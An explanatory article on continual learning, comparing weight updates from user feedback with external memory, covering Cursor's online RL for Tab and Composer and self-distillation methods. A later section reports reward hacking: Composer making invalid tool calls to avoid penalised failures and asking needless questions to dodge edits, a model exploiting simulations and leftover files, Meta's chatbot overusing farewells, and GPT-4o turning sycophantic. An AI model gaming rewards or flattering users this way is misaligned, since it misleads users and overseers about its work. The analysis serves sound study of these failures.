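# Continual learning from human feedback in model weights, compared with external memory

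## Frozen models, external memory and the case for learning in the weights

Continual learning means learning from a stream of new experience while keeping earlier abilities. People do this all the time, but the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly don't. A developer trains a model, then serves it unchanged to everyone until the next release. If anything a user teaches the model is kept, software stores it as text outside the model and feeds it back in later. The alternative is to let people's corrections and reactions change the model itself. Chatbot researchers have tried this on a small scale for about a decade, and since 2025 some of the best-known people in AI have publicly disagreed about whether advanced systems need it.

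A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. It takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Training sets the weights. A training program runs the network on some text and computes an error score, the loss, which is high when the network gave little probability to the token that really came next. It then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This slope is the gradient, and each weight takes a small step downhill:

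new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each gradient update. One update usually changes the weights very little, so developers repeat the process over trillions of tokens. Afterwards they use the same kind of update with other targets, such as people's ratings of the model's answers.

Then the developer freezes the weights, tests the frozen model for ability and safety, and deploys it. The advantage of testing after freezing is that testers examine exactly what users will get. After that, users' praise and complaints don't change the weights, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the magazine Transformer. The article presents this as good for now, because if every reaction changed the weights, hostile users could easily make the model racist, and even well-meaning users would probably erode its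 original training.

### One correction, followed through

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an assistant to sort a month of receipts, and the assistant files the train tickets under travel. The bookkeeper replies that this firm books them as client costs, because it bills every journey to a client. That reply is now in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once when producing an answer. The model computes each new token from everything in the window, so it files the next ticket under client costs. This is in-context learning, which changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. It is also very quick, and in this case took only one sentence of feedback.

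When the session ends, the context window is cleared. Next month the model starts from the same weights and files the tickets under travel again. Preventing that requires external memory, meaning notes, past episodes or skills stored outside the model and put into its context window when needed. Something has to write and store the note, and in the next session the software either loads all the notes or searches for the relevant ones (retrieval-augmented generation). Any of these steps can go wrong. If the note records the rule for train tickets but not the reason, the model will misfile the taxi receipts next. The search may miss the note, or the note may be loaded with two hundred others and have little effect on the answer. When every step works, the bookkeeper cannot tell this assistant from one that has learned.

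With learning in the weights, the developer instead turns the correction into a training signal and makes gradient updates, after which the model gives "client costs" a higher probability for such a ticket even when the context window contains no note about it. The original weights can stay fixed if the developer trains an adapter, a small set of added weights that alters the model's behaviour. The usual kind is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. Transformer compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook and says it needs about as much memory as one short phone video. A firm could have its own adapter, so the bookkeeper's rule would not affect anyone else's accounts. All this is hard because training on something new tends to damage what the network could do before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

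Researchers were training chatbots on feedback from conversations well before ChatGPT. In *Dialogue Learning With Human-in-the-Loop* (2016), Li and colleagues at Facebook trained a question-answering bot on comments from a simulated teacher and then from paid online workers. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), Hancock and colleagues built a "self-feeding chatbot" that estimated how satisfied its partner was. When the estimate was high, it saved the partner's replies as examples to imitate, and when it was low, it asked what it should have said and saved the answer. Training on these examples made it better at small talk, though its partners were also paid workers. In August 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, on a public website and collected visitors' ratings and comments. In 2023, Meta's researchers trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on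 those conversations, including some with users who were trying to make the bot say vile things, and people preferred it to the original. But both the self-feeding chatbot and BlenderBot kept their weights fixed during conversations and changed them only in a later training run.

### Patel's case for the weights

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, has argued harder than any other writer for learning in the weights. In June 2025 he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and in June and August 2026 he published two essays making the argument at length.

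Patel's best-known illustration is in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. A student who has never touched a saxophone tries to play one, writes down what went wrong and leaves. The next student, another complete beginner, reads the notes, tries to play and adds to them. Patel holds that however many students take a turn, nothing they could write would let the last one play well at the first attempt, and that at some point the experience has to build up in a brain. A frozen model with external memory is like this series of students, because every session begins with the same weights and a somewhat better set of notes.

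The analogy is surely right for saxophones, but applying it to office work assumes a lot, because its students are all beginners, while a current model starts every session already able to write, program and keep accounts. A fairer comparison might be a queue of professional saxophonists who leave each other notes on how a particular band likes its songs, and those notes would be very useful. So the analogy settles the question only for the parts of a job that resemble learning to play the instrument from scratch. Patel thinks there are many. His example is his video editors, who learn his tastes and those of his audience over months. He rates a model's work on tasks such as finding the best clips in a transcript at about seven out of ten, and he has found no way to coach it to do better as he would a person. This is one employer's experience from early 2026, but tastes like these are the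 kind of lesson people find hard to put in a note.

Patel argues in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that training tasks must be replayable as well as checkable. He is objecting to laboratories' bet that training models on millions of tasks with checkable answers will produce a general ability to solve problems. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming problem, each in an identical sandbox, and training can pick out what the successful ones did. But Amazon would block a thousand agents going through the same checkout, and Patel suspects that this is one reason progress on computer use lagged behind progress on code. Developers can build a copy of a shop's website, but not of an election, a lawsuit, or a young company whose decisions take years to prove right or wrong.

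Much of what a worker needs to know is also specific to one workplace: how the parts of the organisation fit together, whom to ask, and what usually breaks. Workers learn these things only on the job. Patel compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed an internship. By his figures, 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and that work does almost nothing to improve the model.

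Patel argues for compressing all this experience rather than keeping it in the context window. People keep a few lessons from their working days and forget the rest, and he thinks the forgetting helps. He points to rare people who can recall random tables almost perfectly but struggle with abstraction and metaphor. In the bookkeeper's case, the compressed lesson would be that this firm passes the cost of journeys on to clients, which would cover taxis even if nobody had mentioned them. This is weak evidence about language models because it is an analogy with unusual human minds, though the accompanying footnote is more concrete.

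### What the storage comparison measures

While a model reads, it saves intermediate results for every token in the context window, so that it need not recompute them each time it adds a word. This store is the key-value cache, or KV cache. Patel takes as his example Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights whose design Meta has published. For each token, each of its 80 layers saves a "key" and a "value", each of them a list of 1,024 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

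80 layers × 2 lists × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB per token

Training left much less room. The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, and it trained on 15 trillion tokens:

(70 billion × 16 bits) ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

Since 320 KB is about 2.6 million bits, the first figure is some 35 million times the second.

The comparison is sound as a statement about memory use. At 320 KB per token, a cache of around 430,000 tokens takes up as much memory as the model's weights, about 140 gigabytes, and a million tokens need more than twice that. All users share the same weights, which stay the same size however much the model learns, while each conversation needs its own cache, which grows with every token. Llama 3 could not read nearly that much text, so these figures only show where the trend leads. Newer designs shrink the cache considerably, and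 Patel mentions several of them and doubts that architecture is the real bottleneck.

The 35-million-fold ratio overstates how much more a model learns from a token in its window than from a token in training. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. The other 2.6 million bits come from running that token and the text before it through existing weights, and the model can compute them again whenever someone supplies the text. The training figure of 0.075 bits is an average over an enormous corpus full of repetition and junk, and a fact that appears often may account for far more.

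These figures are an argument against keeping six months of raw experience in the context window at once. They are only a weak argument against external memory, because a notebook stores text at a few bytes per token, and the 320 KB applies only to the notes that software loads into the window.

The link between storing information in weights and generalising from it is weaker still. During the original training, the model had room for only 0.075 bits per token, so it could not store its corpus word for word and had to keep what recurred and drop most of the rest. An update after deployment has no such limit. A week's work of a million tokens comes to at most 17 million bits, and the weights have room for about a trillion. A network can easily memorise a session that size without learning anything general from it. Patel recognises this risk. He writes that training a model to reproduce the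 transcript of its sessions "makes no sense as a learning target", and prefers methods that train on the behaviour the session produced. If an update does generalise, that is because of the training method, since moving information into weights doesn't guarantee it.

Patel also concedes the largest practical objection to his own case for learning in the weights, which is that gradient updates need many examples and a single user rarely supplies enough, while a model can pick up a rule from one sentence in its context.

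### The case for leaving the weights alone

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the fullest version of the opposing case when he talked to Patel in February 2026. He said models already learn in two ways. Training gives a model broader knowledge than any person has, and in-context learning adapts it to the work at hand. He compared in-context learning to what people learn on the job, only "a little weaker and a little short term". A million tokens of context would take a person days or weeks to read. He said the two kinds of learning together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, and he was surer that they would produce trillions of dollars in revenue.

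Amodei's evidence was programming. Engineers at Anthropic had handed much of their work to Claude, and he did not hear them complain that the model lacked a year's familiarity with the company's code. Patel answered that programming is a special case, since the code serves as a written memory that few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support, because if reading the code replaces six months of settling in, then everything the newcomer had to learn was available as text, and the model learned it in context. Both points seem right. The disagreement is about how much of a given job is or could be written down, and that will differ between software engineering and film editing.

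Some experience is too long for any present context window. Amodei called longer context an engineering problem, in which developers have to train on longer texts and find the memory to serve them. Patel replied that windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and had then stayed near that size, and that users reported quality falling as the text gets longer. His figures for advertised windows were out of date, since by January 2026 Transformer reported several models with windows of one to two million tokens. The drop in quality is the better objection, though Amodei said it may arise when a company trains on short contexts and then serves long ones. In the later Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel used that remark as an objection. If skill at short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones without extra training, he asked, why expect practice on office exercises to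 carry over to building a company?

In-context learning has the advantage where Patel admits that weight updates are weak. In Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype* (2026), the host asked Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, whether companies should run their own reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. Pachocki said it can be efficient, but that prompting a model with examples and instructions is a "much more data efficient way of learning", and he expected prompting to improve a great deal.

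Text also costs almost nothing to store. The bookkeeper can open the notes and correct a mistake, and someone can edit a line if the firm changes its policy. When the developer releases a better model, the same notes work with it, whereas an adapter fits only the model it was trained for. Text is also simple to delete. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, an operator who finds a dangerous document in external memory can remove it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

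Some commentators think continual learning gets too much attention. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who calls it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that clever people cannot leave alone. He expects scaling up present systems to produce results indistinguishable from human ones. In the same article, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more modest claim, which is compatible with Patel's saxophone argument. He thinks models would still transform the world even if they never gained continual learning and stayed roughly as capable as they were at the time.

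### What the laboratories have said, and what they have released

Anthropic's public statements on continual learning are mixed. In August 2025 Amodei said the company had some evidence that it was "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Six months later Amodei told Patel that most of the benefit would arrive without it. In the same answer he said that Anthropic was working on it anyway and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. One of the ideas he listed was longer context, so it is unclear whether he meant changing the weights at all.

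OpenAI's position has the same ambiguity. On Unsupervised Learning, Pachocki agrees that continual learning is "really the thing that we're building". Later in the conversation, in the edited text of The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype*, he says he is somewhat confused by the start-ups formed around the idea. In his view, the excitement about this class of models since GPT-3 in 2020 has always been about their ability to learn in context, and reinforcement learning is a way to improve that ability. Patel uses "continual learning" to mean that the weights change through deployment. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what the term means, and a laboratory that says it is working on continual learning may not intend to update any weights.

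Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came closer to Patel's view. He was still chief executive when he made these remarks; *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that he was giving up the post but staying with the company. In January he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that a good personal assistant should do more than hold a user's data in its context window. Ideally the model itself would change over time, but the technique for this "has not been cracked yet". In April, in Y Combinator's *Agents, AGI & The Next Big Scientific Breakthrough*, he agreed with his host that the field was getting by with duct tape, and called shoving everything into the window unsatisfactory. Even a window of tens of millions of tokens would take work to search for the item relevant to the decision at hand.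 But he thought it only about as likely as not that general intelligence needs one or two big new ideas rather than more work on existing ones.

Outside the three big companies, some researchers have committed more to the idea. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel on Patel's podcast in 2025. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they reason that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant updating. All of these people have something to sell or a research programme to defend, and the firms that earn billions from frozen models are unlikely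 to describe those models as a dead end.

In February 2026 the legal and security publication Lawfare stated that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. The "memory" features in current products add stored information about the user to new sessions. In August the Dwarkesh Podcast essay was still discussing what would happen once such learning arrived. As far as anyone outside the laboratories can tell, no frontier model learns in its weights between releases. A developer may train its next model on users' conversations, as Meta did with BlenderBot, but the weights still change only with a new release.

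The one commercial exception that both Patel and Lawfare name is Cursor's Tab, a much narrower model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, updates Tab several times a day based on which suggestions people accept. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. Those requests are all for the same task, and every user gets the same new weights.

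## Learning from clicks and edits across many users

Cursor Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. It predicts an edit, possibly elsewhere in the project, which the editor can show as a suggestion. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key or ignores it by continuing to type. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a large record of how users respond to its suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how Cursor uses that record to change Tab's weights.

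SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, Cursor's parent, on 14 August 2026, for $60 billion in stock according to the technology site tbreak. Bonifacic (2026) reported at the end of November, in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, that the product was now called Grok Build and had kept Cursor's agent harness, the software that connects a model to a user's files and tools. Cursor published its main accounts of learning from users before the sale, under the old name.

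### From a click to a change in the weights

Cursor needed to limit wrong suggestions because they distract programmers, and the code so far often doesn't contain enough information for any model to predict the next edit. One solution is a separate filter that hides suggestions the user is unlikely to accept. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, scored each suggestion with a small statistical model and hid any that scored below 15 per cent. The filter used 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Cursor chose instead to train Tab itself to make fewer bad suggestions, because Tab already had a much richer representation of the code than 11 inputs could give.

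It did this with a policy gradient method. The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in a given situation, and for Tab one possible output is to show nothing. The reward is a number that scores an output. The model chooses its outputs partly at random, users react, and the training program makes outputs with high rewards more probable and outputs with low rewards less probable. In words, the gradient is:

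gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of the log probability of the output)

The second factor in the brackets is the direction to move the weights to make that output more likely. The reward sets how far they move, and a negative reward reverses the direction. This update moves the weights to increase the reward, whereas ordinary training moves them to reduce a loss. Computing it requires only a record of what the model did and how people reacted, not a theory of why they accept suggestions.

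To illustrate the method, Cursor published a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance that the user accepts, is above 25 per cent. Below that, the model scores better by showing nothing. Suppose Tab makes a certain kind of suggestion a thousand times and users accept 100. The acceptances add 75 and the 900 rejections subtract 225, for a total of −150, so the update makes such suggestions rarer. If users accept 400, the total is 300 − 150 = +150, and the update makes such suggestions more common.

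The model does not need to be given the acceptance rate. Changing the rewards changes the threshold for showing a suggestion. With a reward of 0.9 for acceptance and −0.1 for rejection, the threshold would be 10 per cent, and the model would show suggestions that nearly nine in ten people turn down. Choosing the reward therefore means deciding how much interruption users should put up with. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance that it will lead the user to further edits.

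The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Almost all of the improvement came from dropping suggestions that users would have rejected. This helps programmers and is what the model was rewarded for, but it is weak evidence that Tab learned anything new about programming from the clicks.

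Other companies have got similar results without training on clicks. GitHub refined Copilot's next edit suggestions with reinforcement learning, but a large reasoning model assigned the rewards, using written criteria for a good edit. Users were involved only at the end, in A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups and compare the results. In its test, the November 2025 release showed users 24.5 per cent fewer suggestions than the version it replaced, and their acceptance rate was 26.5 per cent higher. JetBrains, which also makes programming tools, uses acceptance rates to evaluate its completion model, according to *Mellum* (2025).

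Each company compared its new model with its own earlier one, so these figures don't show how the methods compare. They do suggest that an assistant can become less intrusive without live updating. GitHub's method was slow, though. The company tried nearly thirty candidates over the summer and found none good enough to replace the May release.

### Fresh data, and a lot of it

The policy gradient formula holds only for on-policy data, meaning outputs produced by the current version of the model. After one update, all the recorded suggestions come from the previous version. Suppose Tab proposes deleting a line too often and users keep rejecting the suggestion. One update makes the proposal rarer. Further updates on the same rejections would keep lowering its probability without any data on how users react to the new version, and Tab would soon stop proposing deletions that users wanted. Cursor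 therefore has to deploy each new version before it can collect data for the next update. In September 2025, deployment and data collection together took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Learning from clicks also needs a great many reactions, because a single click carries very little information. If users accept a kind of suggestion 30 per cent of the time, showing it is right under Cursor's simplified reward, but the average gain is only 0.05. Each showing earns 0.75 if the user accepts and −0.25 if not, so the standard deviation is about 0.46, nine times the average. It takes around 340 showings before the average is two standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for a result that is unlikely to be luck. If users accept 26 per cent of the time, it takes about 7,700. These figures are for one kind of suggestion, and the model has to learn about a vast number of kinds together.

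Chatbots get much sparser feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model for Meta's assistant to earn heart reactions, which users leave on about 0.1 per cent of its messages. They first trained a second model to predict hearts, using a million examples of real conversations, and then used its predictions as one of the rewards. They tested the resulting models on live users, with a million prompts for each version. Even with that many prompts, the smaller of two improvements, a 9.7 per cent rise in hearts, had a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 1 per cent to almost 19 per cent.

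Silence is also hard to interpret in a chat. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) addresses the problem of satisfied users who never react. Training that counts their silence as dislike will teach the model to avoid some good answers. This is less of a problem for Tab, because a programmer who sees a suggestion either accepts it or doesn't.

### The same loop for an agent

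*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for a much more capable model. Composer, Cursor's programming agent, takes a request in words, then reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Its main reinforcement learning takes place in simulated sessions. Cursor added training with real users because the person giving the agent instructions is much harder to simulate than a computer.

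A second reason to train on real work is that a model may behave differently in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks that earn a better reward there.

In each cycle of what Cursor calls real-time RL, the company serves a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, to users who let its Auto setting choose the model. The editor records how they respond, producing billions of tokens of interactions per cycle. Software converts the responses into rewards, and the training program uses them to adjust all of the model's weights rather than training an adapter added to a fixed model. Cursor then runs the updated model through its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' working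 sessions. If the tests find no significant decline, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and starts again, though the checkpoint may still have faults that the tests don't cover.

The cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the data comes from the version that Cursor is training. Large batches matter even more here than for Tab, because each real request gets only one attempt. When that attempt goes badly, it may be unclear whether Composer did poorly or the task was hopeless. In simulation, Composer can try the same task several times, which helps to separate the two.

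Sending out such large models so often is easier when only the changes to the weights are sent. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 1.04 trillion weights. During its simulated training, each step changed the weights so little that a compressed file of the differences took up only a few gigabytes.

Cursor published three A/B results, all for the earlier Composer 1.5. The measure of edits that stay in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and responses came 10.3 per cent faster. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or baseline rates. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewards, so they are clearer evidence that training can improve the measures it targets than that the model programs better. If the first counts only edits that Composer made, a model could raise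 it by avoiding risky edits. Still, Cursor tested the model with real users at work, which most research on learning from feedback does not do.

Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, tested more directly whether repeated updates help. It uses a language model to suggest searches on its home page and retrains the model every day with clicks as the reward. In a ten-day A/B test reported in *AIGQ* (2026), turning on the daily updates consistently raised the click-through rate. The test again measured success by the same signal used in training, and suggesting searches is a far narrower task than Composer's.

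A user's reaction can reinforce only something the model has already tried. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model pick its existing good answers more reliably. If so, its average score should rise while its best score across several attempts stays about the same. Cursor found that both rose during Composer 2's simulated training, which suggests that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Cursor reported no such comparison for the updates based on live users' reactions.

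### Two reward hacks

Composer also learned to raise its reward in ways Cursor did not want, which is called reward hacking. The first case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from lowering its reward.

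The formula shows how this could happen without the model planning it. When Composer failed after a valid call, the update made that behaviour less likely, but failures after a broken call produced no update because Cursor had discarded those examples. Probabilities must add up to one, so as the other ways of failing became less likely, the broken call became more likely. On easy tasks, the rewards for success kept valid calls more likely than broken ones. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures, though it doesn't explain how it noticed them.

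The second hack was harder to recognise because it involved asking the user to clarify, which is sometimes the right thing to do. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. A bad edit could lower the reward but a question could not, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but it favours making a suggestion once the chance of acceptance exceeds 25 per cent. A quirk in Composer's reward meant that it never shifted back in favour of editing, and Cursor says that the share of responses with edits would have fallen precipitously without intervention. Its staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate was stable.

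### Do real users expose the hacks?

Cursor claims that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in simulation, but also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation scores higher, but users trying to get work done will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report", as Jackson and colleagues put it.

That is plausible for hacks that depend on the simulation being artificial. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training tasks in which Cursor removed a feature from a working program and asked the model to write it again. In one case the model worked out a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file. In a real project where nobody has written the feature yet, there is no deleted code to recover.

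But the two hacks that Cursor found in live use don't fit the claim very well. The people who got a broken tool call or a pointless question were real users with work to do, and some were surely annoyed. The reward left out their annoyance, so the hacks could raise the model's reward and the annoyance did not correct it. Staff had to notice the falling edit rate, much as monitoring tools had to find the cheating in the simulated tasks. Cursor also argues, correctly, that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but reward hacking happens when it doesn't.

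Some hacks also please people, or at least do not put them off. At Meta, Han and colleagues compared a baseline model with two others that gave moderate or strong weight to predicted hearts. The strong version got 28 per cent more hearts from live users than the baseline, but it also said goodbye too often. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and it sometimes repeated farewells turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. In the training data, people often left a heart as they ended a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one.

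Meanwhile, its helpfulness score, from a separate model trained on expert judgements, fell by 16 per cent. Most of the extra hearts probably came from a warmer tone and not from the farewells. The live measure showed no sign of a problem, and the team found it only by reading conversations.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI released the update after users in an A/B test liked it, even though some expert testers thought the model's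 behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, recognised over the weekend that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. This partly supports Cursor, since two days of monitoring after release, including feedback from users, revealed a problem that earlier tests had missed. But the ratings and the A/B test had both been misleading.

Programming is a relatively favourable case, because users tend to delete code that doesn't work, even if they liked the assistant's manner. The choice of measure still matters. GitHub says in *The road to better completions* that concentrating on acceptance rates could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many of the accepted characters remain in the code. Cursor's claim seems right where users' later behaviour shows whether the work was good and the reward includes that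 behaviour. Elsewhere, someone has to look for reward hacks, whether the users are real or simulated.

### What many users share

An update of this kind averages over everyone whose reactions are in the batch. Suppose that 30 per cent of programmers always accept a certain suggestion, 70 per cent never want it, and nothing in their code distinguishes the two groups. The overall acceptance rate is 30 per cent, so under Cursor's simplified reward Tab should show the suggestion to all of them. Someone in the majority can reject it every day and still keep seeing it. If that person makes 4,000 of the 400 million daily requests, they account for one request in 100,000.

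Learning from many users can serve an individual quite well if that person's preferences are visible in what the model reads. Tab reads the surrounding code in its context window, and thousands of users' reactions may teach it to follow the habits it finds there. The general skill of fitting in is then stored in the weights, which benefits everyone, while the details of one person's style stay in the text.

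GitHub found that averaging feedback across users had limits, as some developers complained that its suggestions were too eager and others asked for more of them. It concluded that there was "no universal preference" and was exploring a version that would adapt to each developer. Cursor was considering versions of Composer for particular organisations.

A single organisation may struggle to collect enough data. A firm that accounts for a thousandth of Composer's traffic would need about 5,000 hours, or seven months, to produce as much data as Cursor now collects in a five-hour cycle. It could use smaller batches, but its updates would be noisier. The software is easier to obtain. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the loop, which receives users' acceptances and rejections, computes rewards and updates the weights.

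Longer tasks will make reactions scarcer still. Composer's users now usually respond within an hour of an edit, but Cursor expects agents to work in the background for several hours between replies. Each reaction will be more informative, because users will be judging a finished piece of work, but it will also cover far more decisions. Cursor says that in simulated sessions of hundreds of thousands of tokens, a single final reward may show that something went wrong without showing where. Cursor therefore trained Composer 2.5 with short written hints added at the points where the model had made mistakes.

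The bookkeeper whose firm books train tickets as client costs would get little from a loop like Composer's. The loop would turn the bookkeeper's changed entry and dissatisfied reply into a low reward for filing the ticket under travel. Most other firms do file such tickets under travel, so their bookkeepers' satisfied reactions would outweigh this one. The bookkeeper also explained the rule, but a reward is a single number and can't include the explanation.

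## Turning a user's words into a weight update

Reducing a complaint to a score discards most of the information in it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether water is wet and tells it to answer with YES or NO. The chatbot writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." If software turns this reply into a reward of −1, a policy gradient update makes every token of the answer less likely, including the "YES", which the user didn't object to. Training on scores alone would need many answers, some with the extra words and some without, to identify the mistake that the user's reply states directly.

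A language model can use a user's reply while it is in the context window, and will usually get the answer right on the second try. Self-distillation makes this improvement last by training a model to behave as if it had some extra information, even when it doesn't. In ordinary distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a larger "teacher". Here the same model serves as both, and the only difference is that the teacher has the user's reply in its context window.

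### Scoring the same answer twice

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do this with a method called self-distillation policy optimization, or SDPO. The model answers a request and the user replies. Software then builds a second prompt from the request and the reply, with a line that presents the reply as a future message to be used as a guide. The model doesn't write a new answer. It rereads its first one, and the software records how probable each token is now that the reply is in view. Each token then gets its own score, the advantage:

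advantage of a token = log (probability with the reply ÷ probability without it)

Take the comma after "YES", with invented numbers. The model originally gave the comma a probability of 0.60, and gave 0.40 to ending the answer there. With the complaint in view, the comma falls to 0.05 and ending the answer rises to 0.95. Using natural logarithms, the comma's advantage is:

log (0.05 ÷ 0.60) ≈ −2.5

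The update therefore makes a comma much less likely at that point. If the probability of "YES" went from 0.70 to 0.72, its advantage would be about +0.03, and the update would barely change its probability. The advantage replaces the reward in the policy gradient formula, except that each token has its own advantage.

Training can also compare all the tokens the model might have written at each point, not just the one it did write. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the loss adds it up over the answer:

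loss = sum over positions of KL (model without the reply ‖ model with the reply)

At the position after "YES", the invented numbers give:

0.60 × log (0.60 ÷ 0.05) + 0.40 × log (0.40 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 1.49 − 0.35 = 1.14

The training program changes only the probabilities computed without the user's reply, moving them towards the ones computed with it, which stay fixed. If both could move, the model could also close the gap by learning to ignore complaints. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the simpler of the two versions, which scores only the tokens in the answer and gives the same gradient on average as the other.

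The paper also examines the advantages in 24 sample exchanges. When a user asked for a more formal version of a work email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative advantages. When the user moved on to something unrelated, such as a multiplication problem, the advantages stayed close to zero, so the update would change the weights very little. This is useful because people often change the subject without commenting on the answer.

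The method can teach a model only what the model can already work out from the user's reply. It also carries over the model's weaknesses in conversation. If a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, and the model tends to give in, the update will train the user's mistake into the weights.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical justification. They assume that users choose their replies according to how satisfying the conversation is, and that the model revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Under these assumptions, which they call idealised, the average advantage of an answer equals the user's hidden satisfaction with it, minus a normalising term. The model does not follow Bayes' rule in the water example. Under that rule, an answer gains if it makes the user's reply more likely than other answers would. A wordy answer makes "I said YES or NO only" more likely than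 most answers do, so the rule would favour the wordy answer. SDPO gets the direction of the update right because the model treats the reply as an instruction rather than as evidence of what it had written.

There is better evidence that the detail in feedback matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) used comments from a second, frozen model to train a model to solve problems. Self-distillation on a step-by-step critique beat training on a right-or-wrong reward by 16.11 points. It also beat self-distillation on the reference solution by 5.27 points, because the critique changed the model's probabilities mainly where the reasoning had failed. However, users don't comment on every attempt step by step, as the second model did.

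### Training on 14,000 real conversations

For their main test, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from people who shared their logs in exchange for free access. They took a subset of about 3 per cent, selected for signs of feedback such as dissatisfaction or requests for corrections. It yielded 14,000 conversations with about 50,000 user replies. The models in training had not written the answers they scored, so the data was off-policy. The table shows the scores of two open-weight Qwen3 models, with about 8 billion and 4 billion weights, before and after training.

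| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
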